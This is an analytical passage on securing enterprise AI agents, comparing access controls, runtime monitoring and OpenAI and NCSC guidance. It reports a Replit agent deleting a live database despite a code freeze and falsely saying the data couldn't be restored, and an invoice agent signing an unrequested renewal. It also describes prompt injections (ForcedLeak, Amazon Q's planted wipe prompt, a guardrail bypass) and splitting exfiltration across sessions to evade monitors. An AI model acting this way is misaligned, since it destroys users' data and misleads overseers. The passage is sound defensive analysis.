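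Security Boulevard goes further in its account of the white paper, saying that the Rule of Two has "already failed in production". It cites the Replit and Amazon Q incidents, both from July 2025. Meta didn't publish the rule until 31 October, so the incidents can show only what it would have missed, not that it failed in use.

One objection to Meta's rule is that attackers can hide instructions in data that an agent is designed to trust, but the rule would have flagged the agent in Noma's example, ForcedLeak. The instructions there sat in a record in the company's own database, but the record came from a public web form. Meta's rule concerns untrustworthy inputs, and its post gives data "authored by unknown parties" as an example of what exposes agents to risk. By that standard the record was untrusted from the start and had been wrongly labelled, and the agent had all three properties. Willison,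 in *ForcedLeak*, called the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta" bug, and the advice that Salesforce Ben published on it also treats such fields as user-controlled.

Noma's objection has some practical force, though, because labelling is difficult. A customer's words can pass from a form to a sales record, then into an employee's notes and a weekly summary, and few databases record who first wrote each sentence. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by author lineage, which requires that information. Such filtering would also fail if an attacker took over a trusted colleague's account.

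### Replit and Amazon Q

Noma's other objection is that agents can do great harm without any attacker. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live database, even though he had declared a code freeze and told it to make no more changes without explicit permission. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

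Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better ways to restore data, and a planning-only mode. In Noma's terms, separating the databases limits the agent's permissions, and the planning-only mode limits its autonomy. Lemkin's order to stop was only text in a prompt, but if the agent's database permissions had not allowed the deletion, it would have failed whatever the model did.

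The Replit case partly supports Noma's objection. A coding agent that reads only its owner's instructions and can change a live database has two of Meta's three properties, so it could run unsupervised under the rule. But Meta wrote that the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. Replit's deletion shows why a company needs both the rule and least privilege.

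Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, is a weaker example. A hacker planted a prompt in its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, telling the agent to wipe the user's files and delete cloud resources. Help Net Security groups this with harms that need no attacker, though its own description mentions a malicious change submitted through GitHub. Security Boulevard acknowledges the hacker but counts only two of Meta's three properties, because the prompt did not tell the agent to send anything out. However, the last property was also present, because deleting files changes state.

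The planted prompt shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as untrusted. It reached users in an official release of the extension, which they had good reason to trust, so it is a better example of poisoned trusted data than ForcedLeak. It also did less than some summaries suggest. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, a syntax error stopped the planted code from calling the agent successfully, whereas Vakulov writes that the agent attempted to delete cloud resources.

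AWS reported in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that the extension's build configuration contained a GitHub token with an inappropriate scope. The token, which belonged to an ordinary build system, was also a non-human identity. Tighter permissions on it might have kept the prompt out of the extension, even without controls on the agent.

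## Watching and blocking agents while they run

Tight permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing the permissions it has. For example, a support agent that is allowed to refund orders could be misled into refunding the wrong ones. Braun therefore argues for runtime protection, which means monitoring an agent's prompts, outputs and tool calls while it works and blocking the harmful ones.

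Braun told Pandagle that the same model can produce very different outputs when its input changes slightly, so "you can't audit it once and move on." If the online shop's support agent handles 500 sample complaints properly in testing, that is only weak evidence that it will properly handle a complaint an attacker has worded to mislead it. In GitLost, adding one linking word got past GitHub's guardrails.

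Braun then argues that a malicious input can make an agent misuse its legitimate access in ways "no access policy anticipates". He concludes that companies have to watch "every prompt, every response, every tool call in real time", and that they need new ways to recognise an attack. A filter can search for the stray quotation marks or database keywords that an SQL injection often contains, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary polite sentence with neither. If an agent puts customers' addresses in a chat reply, a tool that looks for large file transfers will miss the leak.

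The point about audits applies more to the model than to the program around it. If the shop's refund tool can only pay the card that bought the goods, an audit of that tool stays valid until someone changes the code. Braun also shows that access rules are not enough, but not that monitoring works, because a detector has to classify the same endless variety of wording that makes the model hard to test. A company could accept everything Braun says about models and respond by tightening permissions further.

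### The two layers

When Noma launched Agent Access Control, Braun described two layers of protection. According to Help Net Security, he called knowing what each agent may do "the foundation" and said companies must also continuously verify that the rules hold. Agent Access Control provides the first layer, and Noma's AI Detection and Response provides the second. The details below come from Noma's unsigned product description.

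The first layer starts with a registry. Suppose one of the shop's developers connects a coding agent, which has its own identity, to a new MCP server. The registry lists the server, the tools it offers, the agents that use it and whether it meets the company's policies. The security team then puts the connection into one of three states:

- Approved connections work without further checks.
- Connections that require review go into a queue, along with information about their risks.
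- Blocked connections fail automatically each time an agent tries them.

The team can also approve or block individual tools, such as by allowing the server's read-only file tool but blocking the tools that delete records or send email. The rules can vary by type of agent, user, team and environment, so the same agent could delete records in a test system but not in the live one.

However, approvals can go out of date. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to change data, and advises companies to keep such new abilities switched off until someone has reviewed them. Noma's registry updates continuously, so it should reveal new tools, but the announcement doesn't specify whether a new tool on an approved server is approved by default. Noma also claims that its inventory has "no gaps",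 which a customer would find hard to check because any count based on the inventory would leave out any agents the inventory missed.

The second layer monitors each session from start to finish, including the prompts, tool calls, data the agent opens and actions it takes. It checks for prompt injection, data leaving the company, and actions outside the agent's permitted scope.

The three approval states give a security team an alternative to banning agents. In its unsigned Black Hat article, Noma claimed that blocking AI adoption isn't viable and would "push usage into the shadows". In a milder comment quoted by SecurityWeek, Braun himself said that AI innovation must be "thoughtfully deployed with full guardrails", which is compatible with refusing some agents.

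### An email three steps later

Noma's main example for the second layer is an agent that retrieves customer records and, three steps later, sends a summary to an external address. Suppose this agent works for the shop's marketing department:

1. It retrieves customer records for a monthly sales report.
2. It opens a file from a delivery company, in which an attacker has hidden a request to send the customer data to an outside address.
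3. It writes a summary of the records.
4. It emails the summary to the attacker's address.

The access rules allow every step because the agent needs customer records for the report and often emails the shop's suppliers. Separate checks on the first and last steps find only a permitted query and a permitted email. A monitor that tracks the whole session could detect that the email contains customer data and is going to an address that first appeared in an outsider's file.

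Others have made similar points. *Does Your “Agent Governance” End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, warns that an agent's reasoning can turn compliant actions into a noncompliant outcome. In *AI Agents*, a post for the security company Darktrace, Cunningham (2026) writes that the question is often whether an agent's behaviour fits its intended role, even when the action is technically allowed.

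Darktrace has also described real intrusions with this pattern, although the attackers used their own agents rather than redirecting a company's. Kellie Regan of Darktrace examined three investigations linked to ARTEX, an open-source framework that criminals and spies use to run teams of AI agents. In one, the attacker used a compromised account to list keys and secrets across a customer's cloud services, then collected more credentials, changed security rules and ran scripts. Many of the steps in the three cases looked like routine administration. Only their sequence pointed to an attack, and by the time it was clear, the attackers' access was already spreading.

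That delay matters in Noma's example too, because if the monitor raises an alarm after the fourth step, the attacker already has the data. To prevent the leak, the monitor must hold the email while checking it, so every false alarm delays or stops legitimate work.

The sequence is also common in harmless work. The shop's support agent routinely looks up a customer's order and then emails someone outside the company. To tell harmful uses from harmless ones, the monitor has to check whether the recipient should have the data. For the support agent, a narrow email tool could do this with a fixed rule. The marketing agent's recipients and reports vary, so such a rule is harder to write and a monitor is more useful.

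An attacker might also spread the steps over several sessions. For example, the attacker could use the hidden request to make the marketing agent save the summary in a shared folder, and another agent would send it out the next day. A monitor that examined each session separately would miss the connection. This is a serious limitation given Braun's concern about agents that call other agents, and Noma's announcement describes monitoring only within sessions.

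### False alarms in a large company

Monitoring everything can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because attacks are probably a tiny share of what agents read. As an invented example, suppose a company's AI systems handle 100 million prompts a month, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts would flag 90 attacks and about 100,000 harmless prompts. The same problem can arise when detecting any rare event.

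The detector catches 90 attacks. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms (0.1% of nearly 100 million), so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, the company needs about 52 full-time analysts to check them all. Catching every attack would add only ten catches and would not reduce the false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

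It could block the flagged prompts automatically instead of investigating them. An employee who sends 1,000 harmless prompts a month would then have about one blocked, which might be tolerable. Automatic blocking would disrupt agents more because they take many steps. If the detector checked each step of a 50-step task with the same error rate, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly interrupt about one task in 20.

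Noma replies that its two layers work better together. Because the detector has information about what each agent is allowed to do, the company claims, "detections sharpen and false positives drop". This is plausible, since an instruction to forward customer records is harmless if it reaches an agent that has no customer records and can't send anything. A security team can give an alarm from that agent low priority. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million prompts, including 60 of the 100 attacks, go to agents that could do serious harm, and that the team investigates only those agents' alarms.

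| Invented month | Team checks all alarms | Team checks only high-risk agents' alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 million | 1 million |
| Attacks among them | 100 | 60 |
| Attacks caught | 90 | 54 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 20 |

One person can now handle the workload. But the team ignores 36 attacks that the detector flagged, which is safe only if the access records correctly show which agents can do harm. An agent without access to customer records might still be able to request them from another agent. The gain in this example also comes entirely from knowing what agents can reach, which is information the first layer is meant to provide.

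Noma's announcement gives no figures for how far false positives drop. The public error rates that cover Noma come from its rival Straiker. *AI and Agentic Threat Detection*, a Straiker paper, has a table that groups Noma with Lakera and other "similar companies" and gives them false-positive rates of 4.3% to 21.6%. It cites a third-party evaluation but doesn't name the evaluator. Straiker gives its own detector for agents a rate of 1%.

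The table is poor evidence about Noma. It doesn't separate Noma's result from the others, and its percentages don't fit its own definitions. Straiker lists its own detector as missing 1% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless cases, which would make it 99% accurate whatever the mix of cases, but the table gives its accuracy as 98%. The reliability of injection detectors seems to vary widely, and a 2025 comparison by the vendor Alice found high false-positive rates for some. Published results are also hard to compare, as Constellation Network, another vendor, warns in *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard*.

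Noma acknowledges in its white paper that monitoring also can't follow a Skill's effect inside the model. Its answer, Help Net Security reported, is to limit the agent's actions more tightly. Noma itself therefore relies on access controls where monitoring falls short.

### The case for putting access first

Ido Shlomo, co-founder and chief technology officer of Token Security, argued in the Cybersecurity Today podcast episode *Agentic AI Security Is Broken and How To Fix It* that companies should focus on identity, access, least privilege and records of who did what, rather than on trying to filter prompts and outputs. Token Security sells products for managing agents' identities and access.

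Shlomo's main reason is that agents can receive and produce an infinite variety of text. A filter has to recognise a malicious request in any wording or language. The shop's support agent might have only a dozen tools, and its engineers can specify who may use each one and on which records. If the agent has no permission to read other customers' orders, the database rejects the request however the attacker phrased it.

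Braun's best answer is that permissions can't express everything a company intends. OpenAI's guide gives a good example that doesn't involve an attacker. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is within its limit. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. A list of permitted vendors and amounts would let the payment through.

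Token Security's own answer to this is "intent-based permission management", which ties each agent's identity to its purpose and the actions that purpose allows. That would help with the subscription if someone had recorded that the agent's purpose was to pay existing invoices. But purposes are written in ordinary language, and something has to decide whether a new action fits them. Shlomo says companies need AI to help police AI, so his approach may bring back some of the uncertainty he dislikes in filters.

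The two vendors agree more than Shlomo's criticism of filtering suggests. Shlomo also recommends an inventory, continuous monitoring and a secure way to retire agents, and Braun calls access rules the foundation. They disagree mainly about whether inspecting the text is worth the effort.

Max Corbridge, who develops an open-source security tool for agents called Adrian, takes a middle position in SE Radio's *Max Corbridge on Securing AI Agents* (2026). He ranks defences by how much they achieve. Least privilege comes first, followed by sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment that limits what it can reach). Guardrails are third, as an imperfect but useful layer. Human approval of irreversible actions is last, and he says it is contentious and doesn't scale. He also sees value in watching an agent's written reasoning alongside its actions. The reasoning might show why an agent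 sent an email, although it doesn't necessarily include everything that influenced the model.

Monitoring can also improve the access rules. Cunningham argues that companies should adjust agents' permissions based on how the agents behave. If the logs show that the shop's agent hasn't used its bulk-export tool in three months, the team has a good reason to remove the tool. This would help with Braun's complaint that companies set permissions once and never revisit them, and it doesn't depend on the detector recognising attacks.

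### What OpenAI and the NCSC advise

OpenAI's guide supports both of Braun's layers but gives them different roles. It separates enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action and recommends whether to escalate it. OpenAI writes that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. A detector that judges whether a prompt looks malicious is closer to an advisory check, even if a company lets it block things, because its judgement can be wrong.

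OpenAI wants enforced controls placed as close as possible to the harm they prevent. The payment system should apply the payment limit, and the code repository should reject unsafe changes. For each task, an agent would receive a token and exchange it for short-lived credentials that work only for a particular resource and action. In the subscription example, routine invoices would go through, but a new commitment would need separate approval.

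With the guide, the shop could also catch the marketing agent's risk earlier than Noma's monitor does. OpenAI advises companies to test tools both alone and in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it outside. The shop could find this risk in the agent's list of tools before the agent sent any emails. It would still have to decide what to do about an agent that needs both abilities.

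OpenAI is more cautious than Braun about how much to record. Prompts and retrieved documents can contain medical details, salaries or customer complaints, so logging everything creates more sensitive data to protect. OpenAI recommends recording who started a task, which agent acted, what it did and what changed, while minimising or redacting sensitive content. The two positions can be compatible, since a monitor can inspect a prompt without storing it. But an investigator who later wants to know why an agent sent an email may need the redacted text.

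The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is a useful comparison because it has no product to sell. In May 2026 it wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand. When Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, introduced the guidance, it called for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight, and told organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks.

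The NCSC was blunter in its own blog post, which New Business reprinted. It said an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. It also asked organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, or whether they could simplify a process or automate it with less risk. This goes further than Noma's position that blocking adoption isn't viable. OpenAI is closer to Noma, warning that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

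Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will later replace it. The advice contains most of Braun's two layers. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC recommends giving each agent a unique identity and only the permissions its task requires. Organisations should be able to analyse the agent's activity in near real time and afterwards, using transcripts as well as network and access logs. The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch.

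The NCSC emphasizes sandboxing much more than Braun does in his published statements. It says agents should always run in sandboxes that, where possible, block network connections by default and allow only the necessary ones. For the riskiest work, it recommends an isolated environment with no outside connection. It lists classifiers, programs that sort inputs or actions into categories such as safe and harmful, as one possible extra safeguard when a model's built-in protections aren't enough.

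A sandbox wouldn't automatically stop the marketing agent's email. The agent needs the shop's mail server, so the server would be on the list of allowed connections, and the attacker's message could go through it. The NCSC's advice addresses this with proxies, programs that sit between the agent and a service and interpret the agent's requests. A proxy could let mail to known suppliers through and hold all other mail until a person approves it.

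The NCSC also says organisations must be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so they may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model. OpenAI says that credentials an agent has already obtained may keep working after a security team stops its task, and that work already under way may continue after the team revokes those credentials. A team that catches the marketing agent between its third and fourth steps therefore has to stop the task and revoke the credentials.
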